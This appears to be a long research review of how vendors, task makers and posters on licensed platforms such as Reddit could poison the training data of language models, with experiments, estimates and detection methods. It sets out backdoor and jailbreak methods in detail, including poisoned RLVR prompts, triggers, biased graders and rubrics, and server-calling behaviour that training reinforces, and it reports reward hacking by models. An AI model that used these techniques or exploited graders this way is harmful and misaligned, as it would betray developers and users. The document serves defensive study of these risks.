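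Testing purchases one at a time can miss a backdoor that depends on both stages being poisoned. Suppose a developer tests new demonstrations by training a model on them and then running its usual clean PPO, and tests new preference labels on a model with clean SFT. Both test models would refuse harmful requests, even if the testers knew the trigger and used it, but a model trained on both deliveries could have the backdoor. A developer that approved demonstrations last year therefore can't rely on that approval when it combines them with new labels from the same vendor.

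Testing the whole pipeline would not solve this on its own, because testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor in the final model too. Examining each model straight after SFT would still help, because the planted behaviour was strongest then and a later clean stage could hide the evidence that a vendor had delivered poisoned demonstrations. Developers could also save their most trusted preference data for the last round of DPO. In these experiments that removed a planted jailbreak, but results from Hu and colleagues suggest that it might not remove a backdoor unrelated to the preferences.

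## Poisoned tasks for reinforcement learning

Vendors also sell tasks that a model practises on by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that Mercor, Surge and other traditional data providers now compete with start-ups that specialise in such tasks. The simplest tasks are problems with a checkable answer, as in mathematics. Others come with an expert's grading rubric or run inside an environment, which is simulated software that the model can use, such as a copy of Excel or Slack.

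A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and a good replica of a complex product can cost around $300,000. Exclusive deals cost four or five times as much as shared ones. A lab that chooses the cheaper option may train on the same tasks as its rivals, so one poisoned task could reach several models.

### Who controls the parts of a task

*Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) describes an environment as having three parts: the software, the tasks, and the verifiers that decide whether the model succeeded. Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers, and Deeptune, which Mercor agreed to buy in July 2026, builds the software.

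Suppose a tenant paid a deposit of 1,500. The landlord's receipts show 360 for a broken door and 400 for repainting, which counts as ordinary wear and can't be deducted. The model must find these figures in a simulated inbox and spreadsheet and work out the refund, and a program checks that the answer is 1,140.

| Part | In this task | Who makes it | What a hostile version could do |
|---|---|---|---|
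| Prompt | The question and any instructions | Mercor's expert | Make the reward depend on unrelated behaviour |
| Tools | The inbox and spreadsheet | Deeptune's engineers | Show the model false or planted text |
| Scoring rule | The check for 1,140 | Mercor's expert | Reward a wrong answer |

Lazarus (2026) writes in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that the two firms together cover "the full stack". An intruder in the combined company might be able to alter a task's documents, question and answer key so that they all agree. Before the purchase, an intruder would probably have had to break into both companies to change all three, even though Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. The lab chooses the model and the training algorithm, and can refuse the task.

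### What a checked answer rules out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems to rule out attacks on preference data, because there are no annotator preference labels to swap. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in some settings, according to 茄子. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an earlier survey that presented RLVR as effectively ending reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler. In reward hacking, a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

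The argument holds for preference labels, but the answer key is also an outside label. If the expert wrongly lets the landlord charge for repainting, the key becomes 740, and training rewards the model whenever it makes the same mistake. Wrong keys scattered across a dataset seem to do little damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing 10% of the keys with a model's wrong answers lowered mathematics test scores by 1.5 percentage points. A saboteur would do more damage by falsifying every key on one subject, though the experiment did not test this.

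An attacker can also leave the answer key and the checker alone and change only the prompt.

### A jailbreak planted through the prompts

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak with 200 poisoned prompts. Each prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and its instructions led the model to stop before solving the problem if it refused the request. The checker graded only the answer to the problem, so a refusal scored 0, while a reply that complied with the request could score 1.

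The researchers trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts comply and solve the problem while six refuse, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Complying gets an advantage of 1.73 and refusing gets −0.58. If all eight refuse, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

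The attack therefore depends on prompts that the model already sometimes obeys. Guo and colleagues found them by testing candidates on open Llama 3 models and keeping those that sometimes produced both a harmful reply and a correct answer. Without that filter, attack success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. The chosen prompts also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, so an attacker would not need a copy of the target model.

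The researchers trained five models on mathematics, science or programming problems. The table gives the mathematics results in per cent.

| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
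| Mistral 7B | 25.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Attack success was also between 60% and 77% on the other two kinds of problem. Safety scores without the trigger changed by no more than 0.6 points, so routine tests would have shown nothing unusual. A small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, was even more vulnerable, with 84% attack success after training on mathematics.

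Guo and colleagues report a poisoning rate under 2%, but 200 poisoned prompts are 2.5% of the 8,000 mathematics problems. The rate may not matter much, because 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes. Souly and colleagues found the same for demonstrations.

An attack counted as a success if any of eight replies was harmful, so the success rates are higher than they would be under stricter scoring. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 67% success rate over eight replies would mean about 13% per reply. Some requests surely work more often than others, which makes the true average higher. On another measure in the paper, the average harmfulness score of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

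The trigger is also a weak jailbreak without poisoning. On one benchmark, it raised the attack success rate against the unpoisoned Qwen2.5 7B from 2% to 18%, and poisoning the model raised the rate to 59%. A published jailbreak based on persuasion reached 76% on the same unpoisoned model. An attacker would gain little by poisoning a model this easy to jailbreak, though a backdoor could be more useful in a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks.

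The RLVR backdoor spread further than one planted through 200 poisoned demonstrations. It worked 82% of the time on tests of harmful agent actions and malicious code, compared with 39% for the demonstration backdoor, and it survived two defences that removed most of the demonstration backdoor. But the demonstrations used a single odd word as their trigger, so some of the difference may come from the trigger rather than the training method. Poisoned human preference labels, used with PPO, were the least effective of the three, which fits the results of poisoning two stages.

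This attack would be hard to get past a careful buyer. The trigger is a long block of instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit makes it easier to detect. The harmful requests would also stand out in a mathematics dataset, which should contain none, although they are normal in a project that collects safety data. A simple content filter could find most of them.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

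In their November 2026 study, Lai and colleagues left the reinforcement learning tasks clean and poisoned the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The demonstrations taught Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to send the user's question to an outside server and use its reply. The models almost never did this after fine-tuning, but the attacker's server returned correct answers, so the rare attempts that called it earned more reward, and GRPO reinforced this behavior.

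In one run with Qwen3 8B, the share of attempts that called the server rose from 2% to 97%, while accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought training was going very well. On unfamiliar questions, the rate of server calls was lower, at about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

A version with a trigger was harder to notice. The trigger was a stock multiple-choice instruction that is common in public training sets. After training, Haiku called the server on about 73% of new prompts with this instruction and about 7% of those without it. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and zero. About 40 poisoned demonstrations were enough for Qwen.

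Lai and colleagues also had the server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers and instruct the model to copy the recommendation. Qwen's mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68% on new questions about printers, and the preference persisted when the model did not call the server. The same method raised the share of coding answers with insecure code from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% in a model without poisoned demonstrations. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement but still sent users' questions to the server.

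Lai and colleagues call the attack "hard to use in practice", because the attacker must both poison an earlier stage and keep a server reachable throughout training. Their server also held the answer to every training and test question, which a real attacker's server might not. They had the answers because the questions came from public datasets. Tasks that a lab bought privately would not be in those datasets, but someone who had stolen a vendor's task files might have the answer keys.

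A hostile environment maker might not need an outside server, because it controls the simulated inbox and search tool and could put a correct answer and a planted recommendation in the same document. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the reward would work the same way.

### Faulty and hostile graders

Most evidence on bad scoring comes from accidental errors or from errors that researchers added to study training. This evidence suggests that consistent errors are far more dangerous than random ones.

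Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems and randomly reversed the scores for all attempts at a problem. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A,

where A is the correct advantage. At p = 0.2 training still pushes in the right direction, with 60% of its normal strength. Qwen3 8B lost less than one percentage point at reversal rates up to 20% and about two at 30%, although the margin of error allows for larger losses. All three researchers are affiliated with Handshake AI, a data vendor with an interest in showing that imperfect graders are good enough. Their result is plausible for random errors, but they drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so the model could never learn to rely on one.

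A hostile grader would make the same error every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by training small models on decimal sums with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result. Although it had rarely used the word at first, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit the word in a version where it worked only half the time.

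These experiments applied the faulty rule to every task. A hostile vendor would supply only some of a lab's tasks, and unpoisoned tasks on the same subject would train the model against the faulty rule. It is unclear how large a share the vendor would need to supply for the attack to work.

Real graders contain errors that a model could exploit even if nobody planted them. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. Some language models used as judges have approved an answer that consisted of a single colon. When researchers trained a model against a judge with a similar weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

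Rubrics allow subtler sabotage. In the deposit dispute, the expert could write a rubric that awards two points for recommending a particular insurer, and a reviewer might mistake this for practical advice. The closest experiment added eight hidden biases to a language model that graded answers, and the models in training learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 steps. But a biased grader affects every task it scores, while a rubric affects only one, so the insurer would probably have to appear in many rubrics before the model began to recommend it elsewhere.

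The new environments provide long tasks for agents, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a model on such tasks with faulty scoring. Almost all the training studies they reviewed used Qwen models, few of them larger than 32 billion parameters.

### What a buyer can test

A purchased task comes with a claim about which answers deserve a reward, and a lab can check that claim by running the task. It cannot check a preference label this way, because a second annotator who disagrees with the label may just have different tastes.

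The lab can ask another expert to solve the problem without seeing the key. Barber and Denain report that some buyers already want these blind solutions for tasks the model always fails. An honest expert who gets 1,140 would expose the wrong answer of 740 in the key. The lab can also test the grader with empty answers, wrong answers and correct answers in an unusual format. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, repairing the graders for tool-using agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at the real tasks.

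The model's own attempts at a task can also help reveal poisoning. Buyers often want a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they accept a task, so they may already have many transcripts to read. Under the attack by Guo and colleagues, some of these transcripts would show harmful replies receiving full marks. A preference label arrives without such transcripts, because the model has not yet responded to it. In the experiment with the eight biases, an auditing agent that could not see the grader still flagged all six training runs that had gone wrong.

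Reading transcripts works less well when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Lai and colleagues used a language model to search a sample of their transcripts for suspicious actions, and only one of its 22 warnings concerned a real call to the server. Blocking outside connections during training would have stopped that attack, and logging attempted connections would have revealed it.

A careful saboteur could still write a grader that gives wrong scores only when an answer contains a rare phrase, so tests with ordinary answers would not reveal the problem. If the grader is a program, an engineer can find that condition by reading the code. A language model that applies a rubric has no such code to read, so the lab would have to compare its scores with those of a second grader.

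## Reddit and other licensed platforms as a source of planted text

An attacker needs only an account on a platform to put text into the archive it licenses to AI companies. The licence obliges the platform to deliver the text and the AI company to pay for it and follow rules on its use. It guarantees which platform a post came from, but not who wrote it or why.

### What Google and OpenAI get from Reddit

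Reddit is a network of discussion forums, called subreddits, whose members mostly write under invented names. It holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). In February 2024, Reddit agreed to license them to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Google's announcement, *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, describes access to Reddit's Data API, which lets Google's computers request posts directly. The content is "real-time" and "structured", and Google may display it and train on it.

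OpenAI made a similar agreement in May 2024, worth an estimated $70 million a year according to CJR (2025). OpenAI's announcement emphasizes showing recent Reddit content in ChatGPT, while PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Reddit Partner on Data Licensing, AI-Powered Features, Advertising* reports that OpenAI will also train on that content. In its 2024 stock market filing, Reddit valued its licensing contracts at at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media.

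A crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects each thread along with menus and other clutter, so someone has to separate the comments and work out which ones readers voted up or down. Structured data arrives already sorted, as Search Engine Journal explains. Reddit's licensed content includes usernames and karma, a score based on other users' votes, but not email or IP addresses, according to timesnews.netlify.app (2024).

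Reddit's agreement with Google may not last. The two companies were discussing a successor by September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the agreement was close to expiring and that people at Reddit had discussed ending Google's access for AI, according to 金融界's *AI侵蚀媒体流量！Reddit评估6000万谷歌合作协议，路透社拟屏蔽爬虫* (2026). Google's AI summaries answer questions that used to send readers to Reddit. Reddit's shares fell 21% when its next results included no new licensing deals, which The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) called the stock's worst rout ever.

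By the end of October Reddit had not announced a renewal with Google, but it said it would keep licensing content. Its revenue from sources other than advertising, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter, up 35% from a year earlier. Reddit posts might still end up in Google's models if the licence ended, because Google said in 2024 that the agreement does not change its use of pages that anyone can crawl.

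### Posts that disappear

Reddit's licensees must respect users' deletions of their own posts and Reddit's removals of posts that break its content policy. Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, says that Reddit notifies licensees of deletions in real time and can cut off any that ignore them. Deletion is common; in older data described in *On TheoryOfReddit*, users had deleted 48% of posts on popular advice subreddits.

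These notices could help a buyer remove planted text. If moderators take down a suspicious comment after six hours, a buyer that waits 30 days before using new posts will never train on it, but one that trains on fresh posts might. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* asks whether anyone can remove a deleted post's influence from a model already trained on it. Doing so would usually require retraining the model.

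An attacker could also delete the comments once buyers had probably received them. Moderators would then have less to find, and a buyer that followed the rules on deleted content would erase its own copy, which might be the best evidence of what its model had learned.

### Undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

Reddit uses automated detection, staff review and user reports to defend against fake accounts, according to its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*. Volunteer community moderators carry out most moderation actions without Reddit's involvement, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*.

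An experiment by University of Zurich researchers showed how much AI-written text can get past moderators. Over about four months, the researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. On some accounts, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to infer the other person's age, sex and politics from their posting history so that the reply could appeal to them.

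The moderators had not caught the bots and learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March, after it was over. The moderators then published the names of 13 accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others, reportedly 21. If that number is right, Reddit removed about three in five of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Users had also given the comments more than 100 of the marks that the subreddit uses for arguments that changed someone's mind.

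The researchers wanted to persuade people and reviewed the comments before posting them, so their text fitted the conversation. Comments written to poison a model might look much stranger. Nobody has shown that the Zurich comments entered a training set, although both licences were in force at the time. The experiment is still good evidence that a small team can keep undisclosed accounts running for months on a closely moderated forum.

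In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that some users were human without learning their names. In October 2026 Reddit announced a larger change, partly to stop bots from scraping its data. It would become a mainly logged-in site, with tests starting outside the United States. Commenting already required an account, and users still won't have to give their real names, so this change does little to stop bots from posting.

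### How other platforms check contributions

| Platform | Who can contribute | Usual check before publication | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anyone with an account | Automated filters | Moderators, votes and user reports |
| Stack Overflow | Anyone with an account | Automated filters | Votes, edits by other users and review queues |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | None for most edits | Volunteers and bots, with a public record of each change |
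| News publisher | Staff and commissioned writers | An editor | Corrections |

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Readers can usually test an answer there by running the code, so a false answer is easier to expose than a misleading opinion on Reddit. But activity has fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, so fewer people are testing answers. After the OpenAI agreement, some users deleted their best answers or replaced them with protest messages. Stack Overflow restored the text and suspended several of those users. The protesters acted openly, but they had noticed that contributors could change content after the platform had sold access to it.

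Anyone may reuse Wikipedia without paying. Companies that want a faster, structured feed can buy one from Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Google and, as announced in January 2026, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately, and other editors check them later. A buyer can see the history of every page, so it could prefer sentences that have remained there for months.

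News publishers are the hardest of the four for a stranger to write for. OpenAI has licensed text from the Associated Press since 2023 and from News Corp since 2024. Reuters and USA Today, however, were considering blocking Google's crawler in July 2026, according to 金融界, and The Economist was discussing whether to withdraw from AI search. Editors can still approve work by a fake writer. In August 2025 Wired and Business Insider withdrew articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, who apparently did not exist.

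### Text meant for chatbots

Some organisations already publish text for AI systems to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites have few human readers, researchers suspected that their real audience was AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review used different questions and got a figure of 5%. In that study, chatbots cited the network mostly when better sources on a subject were scarce.

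Planted text can also be advertising. According to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Time magazine has tried hiding advertisements in its articles so that ordinary readers cannot see them, in the hope that AI crawlers will collect them. In 2024, a service called ReplyGuy offered to find relevant Reddit conversations and automatically post comments recommending a customer's product.

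Most of this evidence concerns live search and says little about training. In live search, a chatbot looks up a page d and writes its answer y to a question x according to

P(y | x, d),

with its weights unchanged. The planted text can work within hours, but only while the search still finds it. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it within a day. No developer had trained a new model in that time.

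Text used in training changes the model's weights. It takes months to reach users, carries no citation, and still has an effect after the page is gone. A tester can often tell whether a false claim came from training or live search by switching off search and asking again. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a page the chatbot had just read. A citation to a Pravda site also suggests live search. Reddit's licences cover both training and live search, so one planted comment could influence an answer today and a different model next year.

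### Altering a page just before the copy

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) is the classic study of how planted text gets into training data. It is now mostly of historical interest, but the timing problem it describes still matters. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself on a schedule. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular page. If the attacker edited the page shortly before then, the copy would preserve the edit unless editors undid it first. Even if Wikipedia readers saw the false sentence for only a few minutes, it would stay in the training data of everyone who used that copy.

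Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered about 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took other precautions. They did not carry out the attack. They suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding back recent edits long enough for editors to undo the bad ones. The 30-day wait for Reddit posts serves the same purpose as holding back edits.

They also found that some image datasets were only lists of web addresses, and that many of the domains had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of either of two large datasets. This second problem doesn't arise when a platform delivers the posts themselves.

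### How many comments would get through

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed comments on ordinary websites through an open pipeline for preparing training data. They posted nothing on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then multiplied three probabilities:

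P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of these pages, 71.9% kept the planted comment when software extracted the main text, and 5.5% of those that kept it passed the filters for format, language and quality. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Poisoning worked with 250 documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, and getting that many into the data would take about 186,000 attempts.

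That total assumes the attacker picks pages blindly. The table extends the calculation to two better-informed attackers. The licensed-feed row is a rough guess that assumes moderators leave every post alone and the buyer filters posts as strictly as Graf and colleagues filtered web pages.

| Where the attacker posts | Can post | Text is extracted | Passes filters | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
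| Random web pages | 3.4% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 186,000 |
| Pages known to have comments | 100% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 6,300 |
| Licensed feed | 100% | 100% | 5.5% | 4,500 |

Most of the saving comes from choosing pages that accept comments, which an attacker can do without any licence. The licence adds only a little. At the pace of the Zurich accounts, posting 4,500 comments would take less than 11 months. But the documents that Souly and colleagues used contained hundreds of random tokens. Moderators would surely delete most comments like that, so keeping them online would be harder for an attacker than posting enough of them.

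Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived. Text that resembles an ordinary opinion is therefore more likely to get past both moderators and rewriting.

### What survives later training

Even text that reaches pretraining may have no effect on the finished model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, was an early test of this. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean SFT and DPO. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish after a trigger, revealing private text from the prompt, and preferring one product or claim over another. The fourth,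 a jailbreak, did not persist. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Graf and colleagues repeated the preference test with text that could pass for a comment, such as examples favouring Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. Clean SFT reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Most people on forums don't label their text as a question and answer, and when the planted text had no such labels, the difference after SFT was −0.3 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. These results suggest that flooding a forum with praise for a product is more likely to influence a model's answers through live search than through training.

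In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported an agent backdoor that survived later training much better. Its trigger was a file path containing "anthropic". They planted it in models of three sizes, and trained a second set of models with a trigger made of rare symbols. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, after all the clean training stages. As before, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts issued the command.

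| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare symbols as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The successful poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a changelog, a manual or a forum answer. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent gave only 3.2% with the largest model and the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents that stated the rule as a fact taught the model a belief about what such paths require, and that later training in tool use did not correct it. This could also explain why the preference for a car brand faded, since clean SFT contains many ordinary questions and answers.

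The file path is also a dangerous trigger because it appears when an employee of the targeted company asks the agent to work on a file, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it. Routine tests didn't reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones and, without a trigger, issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Attack success rose with model size, which Hu and colleagues consider a warning for frontier models. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more data, and the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker would then need more poison. The attack used roughly half a million poisoned documents of about 200 tokens each, the length of a substantial Reddit comment. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, an attacker would need 50 million such documents for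 a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

A much smaller attack, with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the tokens), had less effect. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare symbols. That was a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so chance played a part. Hu and colleagues did not test the file path at these lower rates.

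They argue that their documents are hard for filters to detect because they read like normal technical writing. That seems too pessimistic for this version of the attack. Every document has to contain the same web address beside a command to download and run something, so developers and moderators could search for unfamiliar addresses that keep appearing beside such commands. An attack without a fixed address would be harder to find, but nobody seems to have shown that one survives the whole training process.

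### Whether a licensed feed is safer

A buyer knows more about a licensed post than about an anonymous comment on a crawled page. The buyer gets the post's username, karma score and date, and a notice if the post is removed. The buyer could exclude new accounts, wait 30 days before using a post, and limit how many posts it takes from any one person. With a limit of 20 posts per account, an attacker who wanted 250 posts in the training data would need 13 accounts, the same number the Zurich researchers still had at the end of their experiment.

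Votes are a weaker check because they measure whether readers liked a comment, and the Zurich comments scored well. An old account with a good record is reassuring only if its original owner still controls it, and people who sell verified annotator accounts could presumably sell Reddit accounts too.

The buyer also lacks the IP and e-mail addresses that would best reveal a coordinated group, so 13 accounts run from one office look like 13 people. Reddit can connect the accounts, but the buyer learns of it only if Reddit removes the posts or passes the information on. Reddit has good privacy reasons for leaving the addresses out of the feed, but it could tell the buyer that certain accounts appear to have the same operator, without saying who or where. Whether the current contracts provide for this is not public.

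Despite these advantages, a developer may check a source less carefully because it has paid for it. Many pipelines apply strict quality filters to crawled pages, but a team might reasonably exempt a feed that arrives clean and sorted, or repeat it several times in training because it values human conversation. Either choice would help an attacker. In the calculation above, an attacker would need only 250 surviving posts instead of 4,500 if the feed were exempt from filtering. Neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have explained how it filters Reddit's data.

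A licensed feed is probably safer than an open crawl if the buyer applies the same filters to both and also uses the account records and removal notices. If the buyer relies on the contract instead of those checks, the crawl may be safer.

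## Finding poisoned examples after delivery

Signatures, provenance records and identity checks cannot show whether an example's author was honest, so a buyer has to look for false examples in the data itself. This is hard mainly because honest annotators often disagree, so a malicious annotator's label looks like ordinary disagreement.

### Fifty false labels in ten thousand

Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 preference pairs and an attacker has reversed the labels on 50 of them. That is 0.5%, about the lowest rate at which preference poisoning has planted a jailbreak in published experiments. The buyer asks a second annotator, or an AI judge (a language model told to assess each pair), to choose the better answer without seeing the label. The buyer then flags every pair where that choice differs from the delivered label.

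Let a be the share of honest labels that the checker agrees with. The checker disagrees with an honest label with probability 1 − a. It disagrees with a reversed label with probability a, because reversing a label turns agreement into disagreement. For N pairs, P of them poisoned, the buyer can expect

poisoned pairs caught = P · a

false alarms = (N − P) · (1 − a).

The value of a depends on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether a chatbot's reply broke a specific rule. Two people agreed 88.9% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, and an AI judge matched the majority vote 72.0% of the time. The table assumes that these rates also hold for the batch's labels.

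| Check | Clear rule: poison caught | Clear rule: false alarms | Matter of taste: poison caught | Matter of taste: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator on a random 500 pairs | 2 | 55 | 1 | 219 |
| Second annotator on all pairs | 44 | 1,104 | 28 | 4,378 |
| AI judge on all pairs | 43 | 1,323 | 36 | 2,786 |
| Flag only if annotator and judge both disagree with the label | 39 | 147 | 20 | 1,226 |

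The random audit takes little time, but it has an 8% chance of including no poisoned pairs. Relabelling everything under a clear rule catches most of the poisoned pairs, but only one flagged pair in 26 is poisoned. Relabelling also takes about 1,160 hours at the 419 seconds per comparison used earlier. When the labels depend on taste instead of a clear rule, one flagged pair in 157 is poisoned, hardly better than the one in 200 the buyer would find by picking pairs at random.

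Combining the two checkers looks much better, but the last row assumes that their mistakes are independent. Pairs that confuse a person probably confuse a model too, so the number of false alarms under the clear rule could be from 147 to about 1,100.

The buyer can't tell from the totals that someone has tampered with the batch. Under the clear rule, a second annotator would disagree with about 1,110 labels in a clean batch and 1,149 in the poisoned one. That difference of 39 is hard to detect because chance alone typically moves the total by about 31, and the buyer doesn't know the honest rate precisely. But suppose all 50 poisoned pairs contain the invented word "velquist" and the buyer happens to look at those pairs together. The second annotator would disagree with 44 of the 50 labels, compared with about six if the labels were honest. Most of the methods below are ways to find a group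 like this.

A filter that misses some poisoned examples can still be useful if it catches most of them. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to jailbreak demonstrations gives an attack success rate of 86% for 50 poisoned examples in 10,000. Removing 25 of the 50 lowers the rate only to 70%, while removing 39 lowers it to 15%. The relationship may be different for preference labels.

### Known answers and worker statistics

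Preference data rarely has right answers, so it is hard to write test questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good test question has an answer almost everyone accepts and looks like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they run a reward model over unlabelled pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six public datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with over 90% of the human labels for the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

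In a trial with 90 annotators, these questions separated careful workers from careless ones better than obvious tests, which told the annotator to pick the first option. The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because annotators can exploit a small set more easily.

They model a bad worker as someone who sometimes labels at random, so the model doesn't cover a saboteur who reverses only pairs that contain a trigger.

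Statistics on how often workers agree with each other can expose bad workers even when the correct labels aren't known. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight people label each post and removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. This caught workers who hadn't read the posts, even though they had approval ratings of at least 98% on the platform. It would not catch a subtle saboteur, because someone who normally matches the majority 80% of the time would still match it 74% of the time after reversing one label in ten.

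The Dawid-Skene method estimates each worker's error rates and the true labels together, so it can give a hostile worker's answers less weight or even treat them as evidence against the labels chosen. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them hostile. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote. But the hostile workers were easy to model because they were wrong more often than right.

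Such statistics find the 50 false labels more easily when fewer workers supplied them. Suppose each worker labels 500 pairs under the clear rule and a second annotator checks them all. The second annotator would disagree with about 56 of an honest worker's labels, give or take seven. If one worker reversed all 50 labels, the count for that worker would be 94, which is easy to notice. If ten workers reversed five each, the count for each would be about 59, which is within the range for an honest worker.

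Honest workers also vary widely in reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70 for the small group who labelled the HelpSteer2 dataset. In another dataset, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. An attacker with many little-used accounts would look similar to these people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found a continuous range of consistency, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

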